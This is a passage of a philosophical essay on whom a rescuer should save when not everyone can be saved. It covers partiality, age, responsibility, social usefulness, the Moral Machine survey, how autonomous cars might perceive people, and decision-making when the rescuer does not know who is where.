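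Being married is not quite the relevant fact either. Frankfurt (2000), in *Some Mysteries of Love*, asks us to suppose that the man detests his wife, who has recently tried several times to murder him, or that they married for convenience thirty years ago and have not been in the same room since. Frankfurt thinks what matters is whether the man loves her, because loving someone already means treating her distress as a stronger reason to act than a stranger's. David Velleman holds almost the opposite view, that the man's reasons come from the commitments and dependencies of the relationship and have essentially nothing to do with love. Callcut finds this implausible, and it does leave out the man's love for his wife, which is the most obvious thing about the case. But commitments can count without love. A rescuer who had promised to keep an eye on a nervous swimmer would owe him something,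 even if she had met him only that morning.

Tenenbaum has a harder case, in which the rescuer has even less of a tie to the person she is saving. A lifeguard phones Sam to say that a baby called Chris is drowning in a pond beside her. She waves at Chris, he smiles back, and she starts wading towards him. The lifeguard then calls again to say that two babies are drowning in another pond nearby, and that Sam should leave Chris and save them. Tenenbaum thinks she may refuse, although she should have gone to the two babies if she had known about them from the start. He argues that Sam has set out to save this particular child and cannot trade him for two others, because in Kant's terms a person has dignity and not a price. He does not attribute her permission to partiality, since a smile hardly amounts to a relationship.

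Tenenbaum denies that this is a sunk-cost fallacy, the mistake of carrying on with something because of the effort already spent on it. He argues that sunk costs would also excuse Sam for carrying on if the second call came while she was still walking to the pond, before she had seen Chris, and he thinks she should turn back in that case. Many people would feel the same way about the two cases, but it is still hard to explain to the parents of the two babies why a smile made the difference.

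### Age and fair innings

Harris (1985), in *The Value of Life*, describes a hospital with one free place on a dialysis programme and two patients who need it, a friendless 70-year-old widower and a 40-year-old mother of three with a husband and a career. Many people would choose the mother, and they could give several reasons, of which Harris discusses age first.

Harris argues against counting how long a person has left to live, because everyone who wants to go on living would lose the same thing, the rest of their life. Nobody knows how long that will be, and a person with little time left may find it just as precious. Suppose fire traps a class of students in their mid-twenties and rescuers have time to save only twenty. It would be invidious for them to shout "youngest first", and Harris thinks it would still be invidious if the students' ages ran from 17 to 55. He also considers an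 accident victim with terminal cancer. If rescuers pass him over because he has only six months to live, his first misfortune becomes the reason for a second.

But suppose one dialysis patient will live six months with treatment and the other ten years. Many people would treat the second patient, even though both want to live just as much. So they seem to value extra years after all.

The "fair innings" argument is meant to accommodate both reactions. An innings is a turn at batting in cricket, and here it means a reasonable span of life, traditionally seventy years. Everyone below that age has an equal claim to reach it. Anyone above it has had a fair share, and further years are a bonus that may have to be given up when someone younger would otherwise die. In *Intergenerational Equity*, the health economist Alan Williams (1997) made the idea measurable. He applied it to a person's whole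 lifetime rather than their condition at the moment of rescue, and wanted to count the quality of the years as well as their number. He concluded that this kind of fairness calls for more discrimination against the elderly than efficiency alone would.

Harris's main worry is that the threshold will not stay at seventy. If a 30-year-old and a 40-year-old both need the dialysis place, the argument gives them equal chances. But the 30-year-old can complain that the other patient has already had ten years that she may never get, which is the sort of unfairness the argument was meant to correct. A 20-year-old could say the same to her. If such complaints count, the argument always favours the younger person.

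One reply compares a lifespan to the time allowed for running a mile. If most people need seven minutes, someone who gets four has not had a fairer trial than someone who gets three, because neither has enough time to finish. Similarly, perhaps neither 30 nor 40 years is enough for a full life. Harris finds this somewhat persuasive but thinks people value the distance covered as well as finishing. As a compromise, he would let the rescuer prefer the younger person only when no reasonable person would doubt that one candidate is nearing old age and the other is not. In every other case, he thinks the choice should be arbitrary.

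Adding up years of life has stranger results. If everyone can expect to reach 70, saving one 15-year-old gains 55 years and saving two 45-year-olds gains 50, so by this method the rescuer should let both older people die. The method can also put small gains for many people ahead of much larger gains for the people with the most to lose. Giving 121,000 people one more month of life adds 121,000 months, while giving 1,000 people another ten years adds 120,000.

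The rules can give different answers when a young person has little time left. If the left swimmer is 25 and has six months to live, while the right swimmer is a healthy 72-year-old who can expect another ten years, counting years favours the older swimmer. Harris says that it is a greater injustice to lose out to someone who has had a fair innings, which favours the younger one. He also says that we should give as many people as possible the chance of a fair innings, but rescuing the dying 25-year-old would not provide that chance. His compromise works much better when the choice is between a two-day-old baby and a woman of 90.

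### Responsibility and past wrongs

If the swimmer on the left sank the boat to drown the one on the right, most people would rescue the one on the right. Somebody is going to drown, and it seems fairer that it be the person who made this unavoidable. Responsibility might even outweigh numbers. Tenenbaum writes that if two people's treachery has endangered both them and a third person, a rescuer might be permitted, or even obliged, to save the third person instead of them.

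A crime unrelated to the accident is a weaker reason. Thomas Pogge (2012), answering a question on the website AskPhilosophers about rescuing a drowning murderer, distinguished rescues by their risk to the rescuer. The law may require someone standing safely on deck to throw a life preserver, and her belief that the swimmer is a murderer is no legal excuse, because guilt is for a court to decide. Someone who would have to jump into treacherous water has no duty to do so, and may take the risk for a person she admires but refuse it for one she suspects. Morality, but not the law, requires some rescues between these extremes, and here Pogge thinks desert affects how much risk a rescuer should accept. She should risk more for Susan, who recently saved her life, than for Slop, who stood by last week when a rip tide nearly killed her.

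A rescuer on the pier risks nothing by throwing the lifebuoy, so a view about how much risk to accept does not settle who should get it. She might owe a murderer less sacrifice and still owe him an equal chance when no sacrifice is involved. Pogge also points out that a rescuer will know only a tiny fraction of the good and bad things a swimmer has done. This is a strong objection to judging swimmers by their whole lives, but it is much weaker when she has just watched somebody sink the boat.

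Carelessness is harder to judge than malice. Suppose a 19-year-old stands up in a boat as a joke and tips himself and a friend into the sea. He doesn't deserve to die for a joke, but throwing the lifebuoy to his friend wouldn't be a punishment, since one of them will drown in any case. A coin toss would give the friend an even chance of dying because of his joke, which seems to favour saving her. But she may have been rocking the boat a minute earlier. Blame is usually shared, and a rescuer with a few seconds to act can't work out how much belongs to each person.

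### Usefulness to others

The plainest argument for counting usefulness uses the drowning case. In his blog post *Giving priority to good people*, Will Crouch (2012) imagined that one of two drowning people was a medical researcher close to a breakthrough that would save tens of thousands of lives, and the other worked on a factory line. He agreed that both lives have equal value in themselves, but argued that saving the researcher also saves the people the breakthrough would save, so the choice is between one life and thousands. He thought health services should likewise give more resources to people whose jobs do more good.

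Several readers objected that nobody can know who will do more good. The researcher might end up designing weapons for a despot, and the factory worker might raise a child who changes the world. Crouch replied that the rescuer needs only probabilities, just as we would stop a man wearing a bomb from entering a crowd without being certain what he intended. The reply works for his example, because he has stipulated the breakthrough. With real people, the choice depends on how much difference the person's survival would make. If a colleague would finish the research a year later, saving the researcher saves only the patients who would have died during that year. Better probabilities would not answer another reader, who found it unfair to decide who lives by statistics about a group and compared it to jailing people because others like them commit crimes.

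Kamm's objection would apply even if the rescuer could see the future. She argues that favouring the person who can produce extra benefits treats people "merely as means", because it rejects the other person for not being a means. Chappell (2023), in *The Mere Means Objection*, answers with a case in which there is enough medicine to save either two dying children or one dying pharmacist. Three more children are severely ill, and if the pharmacist lives, she can make more medicine in time to save them. Treating her therefore saves four people instead of two.

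Chappell denies that choosing the pharmacist ranks her above anyone else. Her life counts once, and so does the life of each of the three children who depend on her. He then replaces her with a machine that could turn the one dose into enough for the three children. Putting the medicine in the machine would save three people instead of two, and no one would say that it treated the two children as mere means. It would be odd if saving the pharmacist as well made the choice worse. This convincingly answers Kamm's charge as she words it. It also shows that the best case for counting usefulness depends heavily on its details, because the pharmacist will save particular children in the same emergency and no one else can.

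Suppose one swimmer has four young children and the other has none. The children will not die if their parent drowns, but they will lose a great deal, and it seems callous to ignore them. If the rescuer counts them, though, she should presumably count everyone who would grieve for either swimmer, and then someone like Harris's widower would be passed over partly because he has no friends. According to *The contested value of life*, Harris holds that dependants, social usefulness and moral worth make no difference to the value of a life when resources are scarce. Chappell defends favouring useful people in principle but would not want emergency doctors to do it, because their judgments would be unreliable and distorted by biases about privilege and status. Chappell also objects that an official policy would stigmatise whoever ranked low.

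### The Moral Machine survey

Philosophers' verdicts on these cases come from a small and unusual group. The largest attempt to find out what other people think was an online game called the Moral Machine. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) reports 39.6 million decisions from players in 233 countries and territories.

Each player saw 13 accidents in which a driverless car could not avoid killing someone, and chose whether the car should stay on course or swerve. The victims were pictured characters, and the researchers varied nine factors: species (humans or pets), number, age, sex, fitness, social status, whether pedestrians were crossing legally, whether the victims were passengers or pedestrians, and whether the car had to swerve to spare them. They calculated how much each factor changed the probability that players would spare a group, averaged over all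 the other factors.

Players most strongly preferred to spare humans over pets, more people over fewer, and the young over the old. When choosing between young and elderly characters, they spared the young about three times out of four, 49 percentage points more often than the elderly. They showed weaker but clear preferences for women over men, athletes over overweight people, and executives over homeless people. They spared babies, girls, boys and pregnant women most often, followed by doctors, and spared criminals less often than dogs.

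The players' own age, sex, income, education, politics and religion made very little difference, but their country mattered more. Awad and colleagues sorted 130 countries into three clusters they called Western, Eastern and Southern. The preference for the young was much weaker in the Eastern cluster, which includes Japan and Indonesia, and stronger in the Southern one, which includes Latin America. Players from poorer countries with weaker legal institutions were more forgiving of pedestrians who crossed illegally. *Auditing LLM-Governed Social Robots with Culture-Specific Moral Gradients* (2026) lists scores for four countries on a scale where 0 is the weakest preference among 117 countries and 1 is the strongest. On sparing the young, Mexico scores 0.68, the United States 0.63, Japan 0.28 and China 0.10. Japan scores 0 on sparing the larger group, which means that Japanese players cared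 least about the difference in numbers, not that they wanted to save fewer people.

The players were volunteers who found the game online, so they are not a representative sample of their countries. Researchers still treat their answers as the human standard. *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (2026), for example, measures AI systems against the 2018 averages.

### A third option

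The Moral Machine had no option for players who thought a car should ignore people's sex. Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, tested how much this mattered. They recruited 2,352 people in the United States and Britain, in samples that roughly matched each country's population, and randomly divided them into two groups. The first group had to say which of two kinds of people a car should kill to save the other. The second group could also answer that the car should treat both equally.

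The people who had to choose gave much the same answers as the Moral Machine's players, so this replicated the 2018 results on better samples. For example, 87.7% would save women over men. But in the group given the third option, 97.9% wanted the car to treat men and women equally. Because the researchers assigned people at random, the two groups should have held similar opinions. At most about 2% of people therefore wanted cars to take sex into account. The other 86% or so who chose women were reporting what they would do if they had to rank the sexes, and a question with only two options can't distinguish a slight preference from a firm conviction.

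About 80% chose to treat children and the elderly equally. Equal treatment was the most popular answer to every question except whether to save more people or fewer. In a further study, 89.9% preferred a car that considered only features of the situation, such as the number of people, to one that also considered features of the people themselves.

In a reply published alongside the paper, Awad and colleagues objected that the third option sounded kinder because, unlike the first two, it didn't mention killing. It could just as accurately have described a car that would "indiscriminately kill children and elderly people". Bigman and Gray had partly dealt with this in another study, where the third option was for the car to decide whom to save and whom to kill without considering personal features. Large majorities still chose it for sex (92.6%), fitness (88.8%) and status (84.7%). But 53.1%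 now wanted the car to favour people who obeyed the law, and Awad and colleagues noted that support for equality had fallen by 16 to 27 percentage points on half of the questions. The wording mattered, but it can't explain majorities of this size.

Awad and colleagues also had unpublished data from 585,531 people who, after playing, had adjusted sliders to show how much each factor should count, with equal treatment at the midpoint. The most common setting was equality for sex, fitness and social status, even though the same players had favoured high-status characters in the game. It was not equality for age or lawfulness, and most players still favoured the young. Each slider started at the preference the researchers had estimated from that player's choices, which may have kept some answers close to that preference, and the players had just spent 13 rounds choosing whom to kill. Even so,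 the two teams agree on more than their exchange suggests. Hardly anyone wants sex, fitness or status to count, most people want numbers to count, and the answer on age depends on how the researchers ask.

The third option is also available in a real emergency, because a rescuer can ignore the swimmers' sex by tossing a coin or picking one arbitrarily.

### What a camera can read

Players of the Moral Machine knew that a character was a doctor or a criminal because the game labelled the characters. They also knew exactly who would die, which is why the textbook chapter *Social Impact*, on artint.info, criticises the survey for leaving out uncertainty. A driverless car or a rescue robot has to work out such facts from images, and people's appearance is often a poor guide to the facts that might matter.

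| What might justify a preference | What a camera can read | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| A tie to the rescuer | A face, if the system already has it on file | A known face may belong to a hated relative |
| Years of life left | Apparent age | A young person may be terminally ill |
| Responsibility | Who crossed on a red light | The pedestrian may have been chasing a toddler |
| Usefulness to others | Clothes or a uniform | A surgeon on holiday is in swimming trunks |

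Sex and body shape are among the easier things to see, but none of the four kinds of fact gives a reason to consider them. Considering dress would be harmful, because clothes mostly show how much money someone has. A machine that treated smart clothes as a sign of usefulness would save the rich ahead of the poor, and people could improve their odds of rescue by wearing a white coat.

Bigman and Gray suggest that a car could treat people equally by ignoring personal features or failing to detect them. A human rescuer can't easily do this. A man on a pier will recognise his wife whether or not he wants to, and we would think badly of him if he tried not to. A machine has no attachments of its own, and whoever writes its rule must decide separately whether it should act on its owner's. Chappell's reasons for keeping doctors from ranking their patients apply even more strongly to a machine, since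 it would have less information than a doctor and would repeat the same mistakes in every vehicle running the same software.

Such a machine would still have to detect people in order to count and avoid them. It might also need to recognise a child, because a child is more likely to run into the road. A designer could let it use that information to predict movement but not to decide whom to hit. Even then, it might not give everyone an equal chance. Dennis and colleagues' simulated robot favoured human 1 although it had no information about either human.

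A machine that doesn't look at such facts will sometimes miss one that should have decided whom it saves. This matters little for usefulness, because a camera would rarely identify the one pharmacist who could save three children. It matters more for responsibility, when the car has just recorded one person pushing another into the road. It probably matters most for age. Germany's official 2017 guidelines forbid cars to take age into account, but a camera can tell a baby from a 90-year-old woman almost without error. If the machine picks between them at random, it will save the woman half the time. Even Harris, who distrusts nearly every other preference for the young, would save the baby.

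## Choosing without knowing who is where

Several philosophers argue that it matters whether a rescuer knows who is on which side of the pier when the two rescues differ in some other way, for example because one is quicker or would save more people. On this view, a machine that ignores who people are would differ from one that doesn't know. The two machines may seem the same because, if no fact about either swimmer gives a reason to prefer him, knowing who is where should not matter.

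Suppose Andy and Ben have fallen in, one on each side. On a clear day the rescuer can see that Andy is on the left and Ben is on the right. This is a transparent case, meaning she knows who is where. In thick fog she knows that both men are in the water but not who is where, so the case is opaque.

We can judge a throw ex ante, by people's prospects before anyone knows the facts, or ex post, by what happens to them. In the fog, a throw to the left gives Andy and Ben each a 50% chance of rescue ex ante. That 50% describes only what the rescuer knows, since Andy is already on one side or the other. Ex post, the throw saves one of them and the other drowns. On a clear day the two judgments coincide, because the rescuer knows that a throw to the left will save Andy and not Ben.

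### Half an hour at sea

In *The Limits of Kindness* (2013), the philosopher Caspar Hare considers a rescuer in a rowing boat who can row left and save one person in 3 hours, or row right and save somebody else in 2.5 hours, but cannot do both. Chappell describes the case in a review for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews.

On a clear day, with Ben on the left and Andy on the right, Hare allows that a decent rescuer could have all of these attitudes:

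- She has no preference between saving Andy in 3 hours and saving Ben in 3 hours.
- She would rather save Andy in 2.5 hours than save Andy in 3 hours.
- She has no preference between saving Andy in 2.5 hours and saving Ben in 3 hours.

Getting Andy out of the cold half an hour sooner doesn't seem to settle that Andy should live and Ben should die. Yet if the two three-hour rescues were exactly equally good, even a small improvement to one would make it better than the other. This suggests that the men's claims are incommensurable, meaning that neither is stronger but they aren't exactly equal either. Hare calls the rescuer's lack of preference "sweetening-insensitive" because it persists after a small improvement to one option.

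The same pattern appears in choices that affect only one person. In *Share the Sugar*, Tarsney, Lederman and Spears (2024) imagine Patricia, who is choosing between careers as an artist and a banker. Neither life seems better for her. If the two were exactly equal, an extra $1,000 in salary should settle the matter, but it would not.

Taurek's refusal to add up people's losses helps to explain why rescues might work like this. *Incomparable Numbers* quotes him as saying that he empathizes with each person in danger. A rescuer who imagines being Andy and then being Ben sees that each stands to lose everything, and the half hour hardly matters in comparison. A large enough difference could still decide whom to rescue, as it does in Cohen's example of the two people in volcanoes.

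Most people would not criticise a rescuer who rowed to Ben, even though Andy's rescue would be half an hour quicker. Someone could consistently hold that Andy's and Ben's claims are exactly equal and that the half hour breaks the tie, but then rowing to Ben would be wrong even if Andy's rescue were only one second quicker.

If fog hides who is where, the rescuer still knows that Andy and Ben are in the water, but thinks each is equally likely to be on the left.

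| | If Andy is on the left | If Ben is on the left |
|---|---|---|
| Row left | Andy lives, after 3 hours | Ben lives, after 3 hours |
| Row right | Ben lives, after 2.5 hours | Andy lives, after 2.5 hours |

Rowing left gives each man a 50% chance of rescue in 3 hours. Rowing right gives each a 50% chance of rescue in 2.5 hours, so both men have better prospects if the agent rows right.

### Prospectism and Deferentialism

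Hare considers two rules for such cases. Under Prospectism, the rescuer should prefer the option with the better prospects, so she should row right. Under Deferentialism, she may defer to the judgment she would make if she knew all the facts, so she may row either way.

The case for Deferentialism is that she can predict that judgment before the fog lifts. If Andy is on the left, she is choosing between Andy in 3 hours and Ben in 2.5, and would have no preference if she knew this. She would also have no preference if she knew that Ben was on the left. It seems odd to insist on rowing right when she knows she would stop insisting if she learned who was where.

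Hare's case for Prospectism is that the rescuer has some reason to take the shorter route and no reason to take the longer one. Somebody on the left needs her, but so does somebody on the right, and in the fog she knows nothing that distinguishes their needs. Hare calls the choice between the rules "a difficult, open problem" but favours Prospectism.

Chappell objects that Prospectism treats the foggy case exactly like a case with no conflict. In that case, the rescuer can reach only Andy, she can save him in 3 hours or in 2.5, and Ben will die whatever she does. Chappell thinks the two cases are surely not morally equivalent, since in the foggy case the rescuer's choice decides who dies. One would expect this difference to affect what she ought to do in at least some such pairs of cases, and Chappell complains that Hare never considers the objection. Hare knew of the contrast, since he had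 written in *Perfectly Balanced Interests* (2009) that accounting for the moral differences between cases with and without conflicting interests is a major challenge for moral theory.

The objection is weak in the rowing case, where it seems right to take the quicker route whether or not there is a conflict. The rescuer might feel differently afterwards, though, if she knows that someone died who would have lived had she gone the other way. The objection is stronger when the rescuer would have to kill the unidentified person.

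Chappell is also reminded of the "veil of ignorance", which some utilitarians have used to argue that we should choose as if we did not know which person we were. Hare's rescuer really doesn't know who is on the left, so critics can't ask, as they can about the veil, why people should set aside things they know.

There is also a technical argument against Deferentialism. Deferentialism relies on a principle that compares the options one column of the table at a time. If, however the facts turn out, one option's result is neither better than the other's nor equally good, then that option is not better overall. Tarsney and colleagues report Ralf Bader's point that this principle conflicts with stochastic dominance, which is much more widely accepted. Under stochastic dominance, one option is better than another if it gives at least as high a chance of reaching every level of goodness and a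 higher chance of reaching some.

Rowing right passes this test. Both routes give a 50% chance of a result at least as good as saving Andy in 3 hours, but only rowing right gives any chance of a result as good as saving him in 2.5 hours. The same is true of Ben. Comparing the routes column by column doesn't reveal this advantage because Andy's slow rescue and his quick one are never in the same column.

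Tarsney and colleagues add a harder case. In the first lottery, a fair coin determines which of two people becomes an artist and which becomes a banker. In the second, both become slightly better-off artists if the coin lands heads, and both become bankers if it lands tails. Each person should prefer the second lottery, because it gives them the same chance of each career and a better life if they become an artist. But if the two kinds of life are incommensurable, neither possible result of the second lottery is better than either possible result of the first, so it is hard to see how the second lottery could be better.

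They take this as an argument against incommensurability. They add that people who still believe in it would do best to deny that one lottery can be better than another only if it has a better possible result, and that denying this rules out Deferentialism. A Deferentialist could instead stop caring about everyone's prospects, as some egalitarians do, but that is a lot to give up for permission to take the slower boat trip. If the claims are exactly equal, the half hour breaks the tie and the rescuer should row right. If they are incommensurable but prospects matter, she should still row right in the fog, and even a Deferentialist agrees that she may.

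### Six people and a die

The same reasoning matters more when the groups differ in size. In Barnett's version of Taurek's problem, six people are numbered from 1 to 6. Somebody rolled a die yesterday, and the person whose number came up is now on a small island, while the other five are on a big one. The rescuers have one ship and don't know the result of the roll. If they send the ship to the big island, each of the six has a five in six chance of rescue, compared with one in six if they send it to the small island.

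Even here, Taurek's followers could deny that the rescuers must choose the big island, a position Barnett calls the hard line. Barnett argues against them from the premise that we should improve one person's chance of survival if we can do so without affecting anyone else.

1. Alex is in danger. One button saves him only if the die landed on 1. The other saves him unless it landed on 1. The rescuer should press the second button, because it gives Alex a 5/6 chance instead of 1/6.
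2. Now there are six people, each with a pair of buttons. For person 3, for example, the "small" button works only if a 3 came up, and the "big" button works unless a 3 came up.
3. Pressing "small" for everyone saves exactly the person whose number came up, so it amounts to sending the ship to the small island. Pressing "big" for everyone saves the other five, so it amounts to sending the ship to the big island.
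4. The rescuer can also mix the buttons. With two buttons for each of six people, there are 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 64 plans, and she must choose one of them.
5. Take any plan that gives someone a "small" button. Another plan gives that person a "big" button and leaves everything else as it was. It raises that person's chance from 1/6 to 5/6 and changes nothing for the others.
6. So the rescuer should reject every plan except "big" for everyone, which saves the five.

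Choosing from all 64 plans at once avoids the objection that six separate decisions might each be right but be wrong together. *Should We Wish Well to All?* (Hare 2016) also relies on the idea that many dealings with individuals can make up one dealing with a group. It concludes that people should do whatever has the best expected outcome for everybody, even where this conflicts with some moral theories.

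We can work out how many people each kind of plan would save.

| People with the "big" button | Survivors if the die picked one of them | Survivors if the die picked someone else | Average number saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Cannot happen | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 2 | 1.67 |
| 5 | 4 | 6 | 4.33 |
| 6 | 5 | Cannot happen | 5 |

(Barnett's table lists 0 as the minimum for all its mixed plans, but that is right only when one person has the "big" button.) Each switch from "small" to "big" saves two-thirds of a life more on average. The argument doesn't use this fact, but considering one person's chance at a time still leads to the plan that saves the most people.

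A hard-liner might prefer a mixed plan with five "big" buttons, since only that kind of plan could save all six people. Barnett notes that some contractualists, who judge an act by the complaints people could make about it, would have to choose this plan if they count complaints ex post. It might leave nobody with a complaint, while saving the five is certain to leave someone with one. But the mixed plan saves everyone only one time in six. The other five times, two people die instead of one, and the person with the "small" button is always among them.

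Another way to resist the argument is to accept that the rescuer must save the five when there are 64 plans, but not when the only choices are the two islands. This would mean that adding 62 plans she does not want to choose creates a new duty. Someone could also reject step 1 and say that the rescuer may give Alex the worse chance. Barnett admits that the argument then ends, but anyone who says this comes close to denying that we have to rescue anybody.

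Taurek probably wouldn't have taken the hard line. Near the end of his 1977 paper, he imagines people who jointly own something that could save them in an emergency and who must agree in advance how to use it. He says he would have no objection if they agreed to save as many as possible, because "such a policy maximizes each individual's chances of benefiting from the resource." The captain of the rescue ship could then justify leaving one person behind by citing a policy that person had also accepted.

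Barnett notes that Taurek does not say such a policy is required. The case for it also depends on the owners not knowing where they will be when they need rescue. A lighthouse keeper living alone on a rock can be fairly sure that he will be in the smaller group, so a policy of saving the greater number would not maximise his chances, and he would have a reason to reject it. The duty in Taurek's example also comes from the agreement, so it would bind a lifeboat service that people had jointly paid for but not a passer-by who found a lifebuoy.

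### A name, a photograph or a number

The alternative to the hard line is the soft line, on which the rescuer must save the five when she does not know who is where, but need not when she does. This fits Taurek's wish to justify his choice to each person. In the opaque case, the rescuer can tell all six that she is giving them their best chance, but in the transparent case she can tell the person on the small island only that there are more people on the other one.

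In an earlier version of the argument on a blog, Barnett imagines that someone rolls the die at midnight and nobody reads it until morning, but the ship has to leave during the night. If what matters is whether the result is settled, the rescuers must save the five at 11:59 but are free to do otherwise at 12:01, although they have learned nothing in between. One reader accepted this, arguing that saving the five is unfair to the person who is in fact on the small island. Barnett answered that there may already be a fact about how Taurek's coin will land. If so, the person who will lose the toss could make the same complaint about the coin.

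So the soft line has to depend on what the rescuer knows, and Barnett's challenge is to say how much she must know. She could decide to call whoever is on the small island "Sam", but that gives her no information about the person. She could list the six alphabetically by surname and learn that the second person on the list is on the small island. She could learn that person's full name or social security number, or see a photograph. It is hard to believe that learning any of these things would release her from a duty to save five people. A robot that matched faces to a database could learn all of these facts about six strangers in under a second.

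A natural reply is that these are the wrong facts. As Harman (2015) explains in a review of Hare's *The Limits of Kindness*, someone who knows a great deal about two people may find that their lives are on a par, meaning that neither is better but they are not equally good. On Hare's view, this knowledge can affect what morality requires of a rescuer even if she has no loving relationship with either person.

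Daniel Muñoz, commenting on Barnett's blog post, defends the soft line by comparing it to a choice between jobs. Someone who knows only that A and B are jobs should take whichever has any advantage. If she learns that A is a rewarding career in the arts and B a lucrative one in business, an extra $5 a week no longer settles the choice. There is no exact point at which she has learned enough, but few people conclude from this that the careers are commensurable after all. Chappell adds that the facts she learns must bear on what is valuable in each job, so learning the pay dates wouldn't count. Similarly, the rescuer would have to learn something about what makes the person's life valuable, such as their projects or their devotion to their children. A little knowledge might be enough to balance one life against two, and much more might balance it against five.

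Barnett tests this proposal with a case in which the rescuer knows Ann, Beth and all five people on the big island well. She knows that either Ann or Beth is on the small island, but not which. Chappell guesses that she must save the five, because she does not know which particular life is at stake on the small island, though he admits that this seems ad hoc. If Ann and Beth lead almost identical lives, however, she knows what kind of life is at stake there, and Chappell agrees that she could then save the one. Whether she must save the five would therefore depend on how closely Ann resembles Beth, which is strange.

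The proposal also gives Taurek's followers much less than they wanted. Taurek's view was distinctive because it covered people for whom the rescuer has no special concern, and not only friends. The view will rarely apply if the rescuer has to know all six people well and still have no special concern for any of them. Barnett concludes that it does not apply to strangers, including people the rescuer knows only by name or by sight, so in those cases the rescuer should save the greater number.

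Kieran Setiya thinks acquaintance matters, not how many facts the rescuer knows. In *Other People*, he argues that being acquainted with someone makes a kind of concern rational that a description does not, and he draws on Emmanuel Levinas's writing about meeting another person face to face. This would explain cases that are hard for the other proposal. Someone who has met two people with identical life stories is acquainted with each as a separate person. A rescuer can also be acquainted with someone she met a minute ago and knows almost nothing about, like the baby who smiled at Tenenbaum's rescuer. Muñoz suggests that even eye contact might be enough.

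Appealing to acquaintance would preserve more of Taurek's view than appealing to detailed knowledge, because a rescuer on a pier can often see the swimmers' faces. But the appeal to acquaintance is harder to justify. If she has looked all six people in the eye, the five can ask why they should lose a claim they would have had if fog had hidden everyone's faces. Setiya acknowledges that he must explain what acquaintance is and why it matters so much.

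Setiya's *Ignorance, Beneficence, and Rights* (2020) offers a partial answer. He argues that it can be rational to respond more strongly to the facts that give us reasons than to the knowledge that such reasons exist. In the fog, the rescuer knows that somebody on the left has a life full of things worth saving. Knowing that person could rationally move her more. This helps to answer the Deferentialist, who thinks it odd that the rescuer's preference should vanish when the fog lifts. Before it lifts, she can respond only to the fact that two people are in danger, but afterwards she would be responding to Andy and Ben themselves. Still, the argument doesn't show that this stronger response, even if rational, outweighs the deaths of four more people.

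### Prospects under another name

Hare and Barnett both rely on the claim that an option can give each person better prospects. Economists call the rule behind this claim the ex ante Pareto principle. It forbids choosing an option if another would give somebody better prospects and nobody worse ones. Mahtani (2017) argues in *The ex ante pareto principle* that this rule is ill defined, because a person's prospects can depend on how we refer to that person.

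In her everyday example, from *Names that contain multitudes* (2024), she shares some marking with a colleague, Dr Brown. In the evenings she plays online chess against someone called Nerdslayer, not knowing that he is Dr Brown. She expects Dr Brown to benefit if she stops playing and does her marking, and Nerdslayer to benefit more if she keeps playing.

*Frege's Puzzle and the Ex Ante Pareto Principle* describes a doctor, Penelope, who has one dose of a medicine and two patients, Alice and Belinda. The receptionist says that Ms Smith has arrived and Ms Jones is running late, but Penelope doesn't know which patient has which surname. A full dose is worth 10 units of well-being, half a dose 4, and no dose 0.

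| Policy | Alice | Belinda | Ms Smith | Ms Jones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole dose to the first arrival | 5 | 5 | 10 | 0 |
| Half a dose each | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

Changing only how we label the patients can change whether giving the whole dose to the first arrival is better for both of them. It is better for both when we identify them by first name, but better for one and worse for the other when we identify them by surname.

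The same can happen at sea if we call whoever is on the left "Lefty". Rowing right gives Lefty no chance, so it is not better for everyone. Harman argues similarly against Hare's claim that a rescuer may kill an unidentified person to save two others. She names that person Sam and points out that killing Sam does not improve Sam's chances. Barnett had treated "Sam" as an empty label that could not affect what the rescuers should do. If Mahtani is right, Barnett's view needs an argument for why "person 3" is a better label.

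Mahtani considers two repairs. One is to call an option better in prospect if it is better for everyone under at least one suitable set of names. This turns the principle into a form of utilitarianism. Suppose a policy gives six people prospects of 6, 2, 1, 1, 1 and 1. Using the unseen roll of a die, we can invent six new names, each equally likely to belong to any of the six people. Everyone then has a prospect of 2 under their new name. This way, we can nearly always make the policy with the larger total look better for everybody.

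Her preferred repair requires an option to be better under every suitable set of names. Hare's argument then fails, because rowing right is worse for Lefty. Any simple appeal to everyone's prospects in favour of sending the ship to the big island also fails.

Bovens (2024), in *The Reflection Principle and the Ex-Ante Pareto Principle*, objects that this repair also undermines fair lotteries. Suppose that splitting a dose between two patients would barely help either of them, while tossing a coin for the whole dose would give each an even chance of a cure. The toss seems clearly better for both. But we can call whoever will win the toss Ms Lucky and whoever will lose it Ms Unlucky. Ms Unlucky gets nothing from the toss and a tiny benefit from the split, so the toss is not better for everyone under Mahtani's stricter principle.

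This is a serious problem for anyone who uses the puzzle to defend Taurek. His coin toss was supposed to give each of the six people a 50% chance of rescue. But if we may describe people by where they turn out to be, we may also describe them by how the coin will land, and then the toss gives some of them no chance at all. A follower of Taurek who dismisses the 5/6 chance of rescue from going to the big island as a trick of labelling has to dismiss the coin's 50% chance too.

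Barnett's 64 plans are also less vulnerable to Mahtani's puzzle than a simple appeal to everyone's prospects. When the rescuer switches person 3 from "small" to "big", only person 3's fate can change, and Mahtani agrees that her puzzle does not arise when there is only one person to consider. Suppose person 3 is in fact on the small island. Of the six switches, only his own prevents his rescue, and the rescuer makes it for his sake, on the best information she has. He can regret the outcome, but it is hard to see how he could complain that she had traded his life for the others'.

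### The pull of an identified victim

People often do more for a particular person in danger than for someone they think of as a statistic. Psychologists call this the identified-victim effect. The effect does not by itself show that people ought to behave this way.

The effect can occur even when people learn nothing about the victim. The psychologists Deborah Small and George Loewenstein reported two such studies in 2003. In one, people were more willing to compensate others who had lost money if the losers had already been chosen than if they were about to be. In the other, people gave more to a charity when it had already picked a family from a list to receive the money than when it was going to pick one from the same list. This difference in timing resembles the one between 11:59 and 12:01 in Barnett's example, which hardly anyone would defend as a reason.

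The effect also depends on one person being identified and another not. Hare's argument doesn't depend on this, because in the fog the rescuer knows both men's names and knows equally little about where each of them is. The soft line doesn't either, since a rescuer could know all six people equally well. If she can see one swimmer's face but can't see the other five people, she may feel drawn to the one, but neither Hare nor Setiya has given her an argument for leaving the five.

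Barnett admits that he starts to sympathise with Taurek's view when he imagines looking at photographs of all six people and then seeing the face of the one who will be left behind. But he also finds it obvious that appearance should not matter, which makes him suspicious of this sympathy.

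## Unequal and uncertain chances of success

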